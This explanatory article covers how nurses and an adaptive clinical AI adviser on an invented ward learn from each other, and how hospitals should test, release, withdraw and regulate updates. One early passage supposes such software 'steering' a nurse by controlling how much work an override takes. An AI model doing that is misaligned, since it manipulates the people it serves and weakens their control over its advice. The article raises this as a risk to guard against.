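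The particular speeds are therefore no guide to how often to update an adviser. Even the "slow" decoder kept only 42% of its original settings after three updates, or about a minute. In an article published by the telecommunications company Orange, one of its AI specialists applies the lesson to programmers who cannot keep up with the code AI writes for them. He concludes that the AI should wait, but he offers observations from his work rather than data.

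The same arithmetic applies whenever both sides correct the same error, and slow feedback makes the problem worse. Suppose the nurse and the developers each correct 0.6 of the error they see. If they respond to the current error, it shrinks quickly (10, −2, 0.4). If they respond to the previous month's error, the errors are 10, 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1, and the swings keep growing. A delay of one round lowers the limit on a + b from 2 to 1. An adviser should therefore adapt more cautiously on a ward that waits a long time for outcomes than in an interface that measures errors continuously.

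The steering result may carry over too. The machine only needs to be able to measure its own costs and affect the person's, and software that controls how much work an override takes can do both. But unlike the participants, a nurse who notices she is answering more and more questions can complain to her manager.

### Bias that passes between people and AI

Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied judgements instead of movements in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. They then trained an image-recognition model on the answers of 50 people and had another 50 people work with it.

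| Who judged | Sets judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| The original 50 people | 53% |
| The model trained on their answers | 65% |
| New participants, before using the model | 50% |
| New participants, first block with the model | 51% |
| New participants, last block with the model | 61% |

The figures for the new participants come from their first answers, which they gave before seeing the model's answer to the same faces, so they had learned the bias themselves. They also changed their answer in 33% of the cases where the model disagreed.

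The model exaggerated the bias because the original answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with 3% of them switched to "more sad", it reproduced a bias of 3 points. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. If the faces don't help a model predict the label, its best guess is always the more common label. An adviser can likewise turn a slight tendency among nurses into a firm rule, especially for patients whom the nurses judge inconsistently.

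People who learned from other people's answers did not exaggerate the bias in this way, and their answers did not make the next group more biased. Participants' bias also grew less when the researchers told them that the model was another person.

The experiment followed a chain of separate groups, and nobody retrained the model on the answers of people who had used it, so the study does not show how far the bias would grow over several rounds. The original bias was also partly due to inexperience. "More sad" answers fell from 57% in the first block to 52% in the later ones, so a model trained only on answers from the later blocks would have had less bias to exaggerate. The same influence can be useful, since Glickman and Sharot report that working with an accurate AI improved people's judgements.

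### Advising someone who is still learning

An adviser that learns from an operator's choices usually relies on the operator knowing what she wants. A nurse who is new to the software may not know whether a risk percentage or a list of warning signs will help her more. Lawrence Chan and colleagues called this kind of problem the assistive multi-armed bandit. The person learns how good each option is by trying it, while the machine sees which option she chose but not how well it worked.

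Suppose that the list helps a nurse with 80% of patients and the percentage with 50%, and compare two ways of learning this:

- Nurse A keeps a format while it helps and switches as soon as it fails. On her own she gets help with 71% of patients. But she stays with the list 80% of the time and with the percentage 50% of the time, so software that watches her can work out both success rates. If it then always shows the list, she gets help with 80%.
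- Nurse B tries each format ten times and then keeps the one that did better. She ends up with the list 92% of the time and gets help with 78% of patients in the long run. Once she has settled, her choices show only which format she picked, so the software cannot tell whether she is among the 8% who picked wrongly.

Nurse B learns better alone, but nurse A does better with the software because her choices reveal more. Chan and colleagues proved that this reversal can happen. The reversal depends on the software having the right model of how each nurse learns. If the software assumed that nurse B switches formats after every failure, it would wrongly infer that a format had succeeded every time she stayed with it.

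The nurse also has to learn when to trust the adviser. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, analyse how hard this is for yes-or-no decisions. They measure regret, which is how much worse the person does over T decisions than if she had followed the best rule from the start. With |H| levels of her own confidence and |B| levels of the AI's, the expected regret of any way of learning can be as high as the order of

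√(|H| · |B| · T).

A nurse who has 5 levels of confidence in her own judgment and sees 20 levels of confidence from the AI has 100 combinations to learn about. If the two kinds of confidence are perfectly aligned, a learner can keep regret to the order of √(|H| · T · log T), where |H| is the number of her own confidence levels and T is the number of decisions. This no longer depends on the number of AI levels. Tests on data from two studies with people suggest that imperfect alignment helps too. The theory assumes that she finds out the right choice after every decision, but nurses often can't. If an update changed what the AI means by "70% confident", she would also have to start learning again.

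Te'eni and colleagues have proposed a design in which both sides are meant to keep learning. *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* applies ideas about how people learn from one another to a system for classifying messages, so that experts learn from the model as well as correct it. A related paper, *What it takes to control AI by design*, describes such a system as alternating between a stable mode and an adaptive mode, each with its own controls. On the ward, nurses would use a fixed version of the adviser in the stable mode. In the adaptive mode, they and the developers would review cases where the nurses and the adviser disagreed and decide which side should change.

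### Choosing who adapts, how fast and when

Developers can change an adviser's software in a day but cannot reset the habits of the nurses who use it. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) builds a general theory on this asymmetry. It is usually better for the developers to correct the adviser's known errors before release and then leave it unchanged while the nurses learn. If an error turns up later, the developers can make one correction and wait for the nurses' decisions to settle before making another. The escalation threshold should move towards the nurses' habits only within the limits the hospital has set.

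If both sides have to adapt at once, the developers can choose the adviser's speed to suit the nurses. The error disappears fastest when a + b = 1, so an adviser working with a nurse who removes 0.8 of an error should remove 0.2. If some nurses remove 0.2 and others 1.2, an adviser that removes 0.4 will settle with both. An adviser that removes 1.0 would settle with the slower nurses, but with the faster ones the error would swing further each month.

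Heydari's theory also helps decide when an update is worth the disruption. A new arrangement is better than the present one if

Δ + γL > κ,

where Δ is the immediate change in performance, L is the change in future value, γ is the weight on the future, and κ is the cost of switching. Suppose an update costs the ward 5 units while nurses relearn the adviser, then saves 1 unit a month, and costs 1 unit to install. If γ is close to 1 and the update stays in place for ten months after the relearning, it brings a net gain of about 5 units, well above the installation cost. If the developers replace it after three, it loses 2 units even before that cost. A series of updates, each better than the last, can therefore leave a ward worse off if they come too quickly.

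An adviser can follow a fixed rule and still vary its advice between people and over time. In a simulation of scarce human review, Heydari found that a simple, fixed priority rule kept nearly all the benefit of the best adaptive policy. The rule sent reviewers to different tasks as skills developed. Nurses could learn such a rule once, but the result comes from a model, not a workplace.

#### Warning signs

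Oscillation shows up as errors that change sign after successive updates. The size of each error relative to the last indicates how strongly the pair is correcting. Errors of 10, −6 and 3.6 imply that a + b is 1.6, but they don't show how much each party contributes, since shares of 0.8 and 0.8 would produce the same errors as 1.4 and 0.2. The developers can measure their own share by running the old and new versions on the same patients. They can attribute the rest to the nurse only if nothing else on the ward has changed.

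Freezing the adviser for a round is a cleaner test. An error of 10 will fall to 2 if the nurse removes 80% of it, but only to 8 if she removes 20%. It also stops the adviser from adding to the swings while the developers investigate.

An error that both sides agree on is harder to spot, because disagreements become rarer and everyone seems satisfied. Developers should compare the shared threshold with the one the hospital set, and the risk figures with outcomes. They should also record where each side started. In the example that ended at 17.5%, this record would show that the adviser had moved 7.5 percentage points and the nurse 2.5, although the adviser had been right.

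Such a record also shows whether only one side is adapting. If only the adviser adapts, it may end up repeating what the nurses already think. If only the nurses adapt, they may stop catching its errors, and their unaided skill may decline. Comparing assisted with unassisted work would then exaggerate the adviser's benefit, as with the colonoscopies. In Heydari's example, assisted performance falls from 90 to 85 and unaided human performance from 80 to 70, so the apparent benefit grows from 10 points to 15.

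## Testing, releasing and withdrawing updates

An update that corrects a real error still makes nurses relearn part of what they know about the adviser, and it may introduce new errors. The developers on the invented ward therefore need to find out what it does before everyone depends on it. They can take these steps in order:

| Step | What the developers do | Failure it can catch |
|---|---|---|
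| Freeze | Fix the candidate's model, threshold and wording, and give it a version number | The version they release differs from the one they tested |
| Test | Score it against the fixed objective, on past cases they never trained on | The adviser has learned to please nurses or to copy their mistakes |
| Compare | Set its advice beside the live version's, case by case | A better average hides new errors |
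| Run unseen | Let it assess live patients without showing nurses its advice | Data arrive late or incomplete, or patients differ from those in the test |
| Release to a few | Give it to a small group of nurses | Nurses misread the new advice or trust it too much |
| Explain | Tell nurses for which patients the advice has changed | Nurses act on outdated beliefs about the adviser |
| Monitor | Track outcomes, overrides and a sample of unassisted decisions | Harm is rare or builds up slowly |
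| Withdraw | Restore the old version if results cross a limit set in advance | Harm continues while people argue about its cause |

The first group of nurses to use the new version needs the explanation before its first shift. Moghaddam and Alipour found that researchers who propose adaptive systems rarely specify how to validate, activate or revoke an update. Their own example, a factory floor that people share with robots, includes a silent test, a check before activation and a way to revert the update.

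### How a more accurate update can do harm

Suppose a doctor has learned that she can trust a program's predictions about which elderly patients will return to hospital. The developers replace it with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but the new version makes its mistakes on elderly patients. Bansal and colleagues use this example to argue that updates to an adviser should be backward compatible, which in software engineering means that a new version still works with older programs. An update to an adviser is compatible if people can still trust it in the cases where they learned to trust the old version.

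They measure this with a compatibility score:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right).

Suppose an update raises the ward adviser's accuracy from 85% to 88%, but 4% of all cases go from right to wrong. Both versions are then right in 81% of cases, so C is 81/85, or 95.3%. Another 7% of cases go from wrong to right. The advice therefore changes for 11% of patients, although accuracy rises by only 3 points.

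Whether the new errors matter depends on which advice the nurse checks. Suppose the old version made errors only for kinds of patient she has learned to check, and she catches 80% of the errors for those patients. She accepts the rest of the advice unchecked.

| Version | Adviser's errors per 100 patients | Errors the nurse misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 15 | 3 |
| New, with 4 errors where she does not check | 12 | 1.6 + 4 = 5.6 |
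| New, equally accurate but with no new errors | 12 | 2.4 |

The incompatible update nearly doubles the number of wrong decisions, even though the adviser makes fewer mistakes. Even one new error per 100 patients would cancel the benefit until the operator learned to look for it (0.2 × 11 + 1 = 3.2).

#### The experiments

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which online workers sorted objects into defective and not defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The true answers were random, so players could not learn to sort the objects themselves, but they could learn when Marvin failed. Accepting its advice earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. Players could instead have the game compute the correct answer, which earned nothing. Since Marvin was right 80% of the time, players who always accepted its advice would break even on average.

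Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. One group received a compatible update, after which Marvin made errors only on objects it had previously got wrong. If it had failed on blue squares, for instance, it might now fail only on small blue squares. Another group received an incompatible update, after which Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. Players did better after the compatible update, but after the incompatible one they did worse than if Marvin had not been updated.

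A player who knew exactly when Marvin failed would earn 3.2 cents a round before the update. If she kept trusting Marvin on the same objects after the update, and all of the new errors fell among them, she would earn 0.2 cents a round (0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16).

In the experiment, performance settled again after the disruption. But players had immediate feedback, and Marvin's failures followed a simple rule about visible features. Without these advantages, a nurse might take much longer to notice a new kind of error.

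The researchers also checked whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. Using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, they trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. The second model always ranked cases better, but it was right in only 40% to 76% of the cases that the first had got right. Routine updates would probably preserve more of the correct answers, because developers seldom have 25 times as much data as for the previous version.

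#### Training for compatibility

Developers can make new errors less likely by penalising them during training. If L is the usual measure of error, Bansal and colleagues minimise

L + λ · D,

where D equals L for cases the old version got right and 0 for the others. With λ = 1, a mistake on a case that the old version got right counts twice. On all three datasets, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility cost more. Training the new model to imitate the old one's predictions worked less well, since those predictions were less accurate and their probabilities less reliable.

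On the ward, the developers should use outcomes or independent review to judge which old advice was right. If they used the decisions nurses made with the adviser's help instead, any wrong advice the nurses had accepted would count as right, and the penalty would apply to updates that corrected it.

They should also weigh new errors by their consequences. The score counts a needless call and a missed deterioration equally, but under the ward's weighting, four missed deteriorations lose 40 units and four needless calls lose 4. Perfect compatibility is a poor goal because it could rule out an update that corrected 15 errors and introduced one.

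### From a silent run to a withdrawal

Comparing the two versions on the same patients takes far less data than comparing their averages on different patients. In the example, the developers would need about 940 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new version is more accurate, at the usual significance level. With separate groups, they would need about 4,100. The ward would see 940 patients in nine or ten days. Senior nurses would have to review only the hundred or so cases where the versions disagreed, which would take about 17 hours at ten minutes each.

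A silent run cannot show how nurses respond to the new advice, because they are still reading the old advice. The developers need the small release to find that out. They should assign versions by nurse, because a nurse whose version changed from patient to patient could not learn either version. They should also choose the nurses at random, because volunteers may be unusually keen or good with software.

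The small release is slow to reveal subtle harm. Detecting the rise from 3 to 5.6 wrong decisions per 100 would take about 950 decisions with each version. If nurses used the new version for a fifth of the ward's 100 daily decisions, reaching that number would take 48 days, or longer if the nurses differed much from one another. A small release is therefore better for catching obvious problems, such as nurses misreading a new risk scale.

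A useful explanation of the update identifies which patients it affects. For example, "the adviser now misses more deteriorations in patients with dementia" helps a nurse decide whom to check, unlike "accuracy has improved to 88%". Bansal and colleagues caution that experts may not have time to be retrained after every update, and that a new model can differ from the old one in too many ways for anyone to summarise.

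After the full release, the developers can keep the old version running without showing its advice to operators. They will then know, for each patient who deteriorates, whether the old version would have given better advice. They should also decide in advance what would make them withdraw the update, for example three missed deteriorations in a month among patients whom the old version would have escalated.

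Withdrawing an update is itself an update, and it becomes more disruptive with time. For nurses who have adapted to the new version, the old one gets right only 81 of the 88 cases that the new one got right, a compatibility score of 92%, compared with 95.3% for the original update. If harm appears in one group of patients, it may be better to switch off the advice only for that group.

The old version must also still work. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, an article on European law in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, recommends writing down what replaces a failed system, who is notified and how accurate the replacement should be. It adds that an untested fallback is only an assumption. The hospital should therefore rehearse going back to the old version. The developers should label decisions made under the withdrawn version so that its errors do not enter the next round of training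 unnoticed.

### Evaluating the pair over time

These steps show whether one version is better than the last. To find out whether learning from operators is worthwhile at all, researchers would have to follow nurses and advisers together for months. They could randomly assign wards to have no adviser, an adviser that stays fixed, or an adviser that keeps learning. Nurses in every group would also take periodic tests on simulated patients, without advice. Reviewers would judge the nurses' decisions without knowing which group each nurse was in or what advice the nurse had received.

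Suppose that all three groups scored 80% on the first unassisted test, and that the trial produced these invented results:

| Group | Right decisions at work, month 1 | At work, month 6 | Test without advice, month 6 | Adviser alone, month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 80% | 82% | 82% | – |
| Frozen adviser | 86% | 87% | 79% | 85% |
| Learning adviser | 86% | 90% | 76% | 91% |

By month 6, nurses with the frozen adviser score 5 points higher than nurses with no adviser, and nurses with the learning adviser score another 3 points higher. But without advice, nurses who have been using the learning adviser score 6 points lower than nurses who never had an adviser. If the researchers had no group without an adviser and compared these nurses only with their own unassisted results, they would estimate the benefit at 14 points instead of 8.

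The last column is needed to test for complementarity, meaning that the pair does better than either member alone. The frozen adviser and its nurses achieve this, but the learning adviser does slightly better without its nurses. A hospital might still keep the nurses in charge, for example because they catch the rare, dangerous errors, but the average score would not justify that choice.

In a final session, the researchers could give the learning adviser to nurses who had used the frozen one. If these nurses scored 88%, the better model would account for 1 of the 3 points gained from updates, and experience with that model for up to 2. Some of that 2-point gap might close as the nurses lost habits they had formed with the frozen adviser.

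Moghaddam and Alipour set similar minimum requirements for this kind of test. The same partners should work together repeatedly. Researchers should compare each session's results with those of the better partner working alone, and track appropriate reliance throughout.

Such a trial would be expensive. Researchers need to assign whole wards, since nurses on the same ward share patients and talk about the adviser. Decisions made on the same ward also tend to be alike. Even if the resemblance is slight (an intraclass correlation of 0.01), 1,000 decisions from one ward contain about as much information as 91 independent ones. Adding wards would therefore help much more than collecting more decisions per ward.

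#### How little evidence there is

Few studies come close to this design. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, 7 involve two-way adaptation. One of these is a theory about whole populations and another is a system that mediates between members of a group, so fewer than 7 concern an adviser and its operator. The 11 works that followed people and AI beyond a single episode are unlikely to settle what happens over months of use.

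There is more evidence on complementarity, and it is mostly discouraging. Moghaddam and Alipour cite a preregistered meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, which are the tasks advisers are meant to help with. Advice may still have helped the people who received it, because a nurse who improves from 80% to 87% with an adviser that scores 90% alone counts as a loss in this comparison. The average also does not show whether pairs improve as they get used to each other.

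An analysis of 52 clinical studies found that clinicians and AI essentially never reached full complementarity. Clinicians did better when they saw the advice alongside the case than when they saw it afterwards, and senior clinicians gained almost nothing from later advice. This conflicts with the Cognitive Shadow experiment, in which people who decided first were more accurate. Asking nurses to decide first gives developers cleaner data, but the hospital should test whether it also makes the advice less useful.

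### Frequent updates or a locked adviser

The strongest reason to update quickly is that delay can harm patients. The wrong advice about patients on strong painkillers leads to 8 more missed deteriorations per 100 such patients. With five of these patients a day, waiting 90 days after finding the error for the next scheduled release would mean about 36 more missed deteriorations. Frequent updates also let an adviser keep up with new drugs and changing patients, and small updates make it easier to trace a problem to its cause.

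A locked adviser stays the same until its developers release a new version. Nurses can learn its weaknesses, and test results still apply to the version in use. If a patient is harmed, investigators can find out what the adviser would have recommended in the same case. Locking does not keep the adviser's performance constant, however, because patients and nurses still change.

Releasing updates quickly also limits what the developers can check. Cursor can release a new version of its coding agent every five hours. In that time, the ward would make about 21 decisions, and the update with 4% new errors would on average have produced fewer than one new error. Cursor has enough users to measure small changes within hours, and programmers can often see that code fails and undo it. The ward makes too few decisions to measure small changes that quickly, and its staff cannot as often spot a mistake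 and undo it.

For an adviser like the ward's, it seems best to collect decisions continuously but release new versions rarely. Urgent corrections need a separate process. The developers could switch off the advice for patients on painkillers the same day, without waiting for a new model. They could later release a correction that changed the advice only for those patients, so that what nurses had learned about the advice for everyone else would still hold.

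### Rules in the European Union and the United States

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which include certain uses of AI in areas such as employment and some AI in products that already need safety approval. Article 15(4) requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. EU AI Regulation Decoded calls this the article's "most under-documented obligation". Its example is a hiring tool that learns outcomes only for the candidates it put forward. The same problem of missing outcomes arises when nurses escalate a patient.

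This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The requirements for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists separately, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

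Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives makers of older advisers a reason not to update them, even where an update would help patients. The clause does not define how much retraining would count as a significant change, so it is unclear whether an adviser that learns every month would remain exempt.

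The European Parliament and Council amended the EU's aviation safety law so that future rules on AI safety components must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account, including Article 15. The amendment leaves it to the more detailed aviation rules to decide whether a cockpit adviser may learn in flight.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers submit a plan for future updates together with a device (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the updates it describes without applying again each time.

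*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) says that such a plan lists the specific changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each one, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. The testing part covers separate test data, pass marks fixed in advance, notices to users, monitoring and the conditions for going back to an earlier version. These largely match the steps for the ward.

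The plan may cover both automatic and manual updates, whether they are made everywhere or at a single hospital, so it could in principle cover an adviser that learns from one ward's nurses. But the changes must stay within the device's intended use. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer may retrain patient-monitoring software to reduce false alarms, but may not add a new kind of prediction. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may be breaking the law.

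A plan can still miss the kind of harm that Bansal and colleagues found. Brown and Szewczyk report that manufacturers should verify that an update does not worsen the specifications it was not meant to change. If those specifications are averages, such as the share of deteriorations detected, they can stay the same even when the updated adviser makes its errors on patients whom nurses have stopped checking. A manufacturer could guard against this by including a minimum compatibility score in its plan.

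### What operators know and agree to

Opportunistic learning takes no extra effort from nurses, so they may not know that it is happening. The EU has detailed consent rules for a related situation, the testing of high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, those who run such tests must tell participants the purpose and expected length of the test and, except in some police work, obtain their freely given consent. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can ask for their personal data to be deleted. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output.

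These rules cover taking part in a test. Agreeing to a six-week test is different from agreeing that the adviser may train on every decision for years afterwards. A hospital should explain this long-term training separately, even if the law doesn't require it.

Consent is harder to obtain fairly at work than in an experiment, because a nurse may worry about what her manager will think if she refuses. She may also worry that managers will use the training records to judge her, which would give her a reason to accept advice she doubts and make her decisions less useful for training. The hospital can reduce both problems by not telling managers who has refused and by keeping the records out of performance reviews.

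Refusals can also bias the data. Suppose half the nurses on a ward escalate 30% of their patients and the other half escalate 10%, for an overall rate of 20%. If half of the more cautious nurses refuse, the rate in the training data falls to about 17%. The developers can correct for this if they know the ward's overall rate, but they can't correct for the loss of anything only the missing nurses notice.

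Leaving later is more complicated than refusing at the start, because deleting a nurse's records does not remove what the adviser has already learned from them. The developers could leave her records out when they next retrain the model from scratch, and they should tell her beforehand how long that might take.

Nurses who know about the training may change their decisions, perhaps overriding advice they would otherwise have accepted, in order to influence what the adviser learns. The developers can check for this by comparing decisions before and after they announce the training. But nurses who know about the training can also help by marking decisions the adviser should not learn from. A nurse who observed a patient only because no doctor was free could do this with a single click, giving the developers information they could not have worked out from the decision itself.
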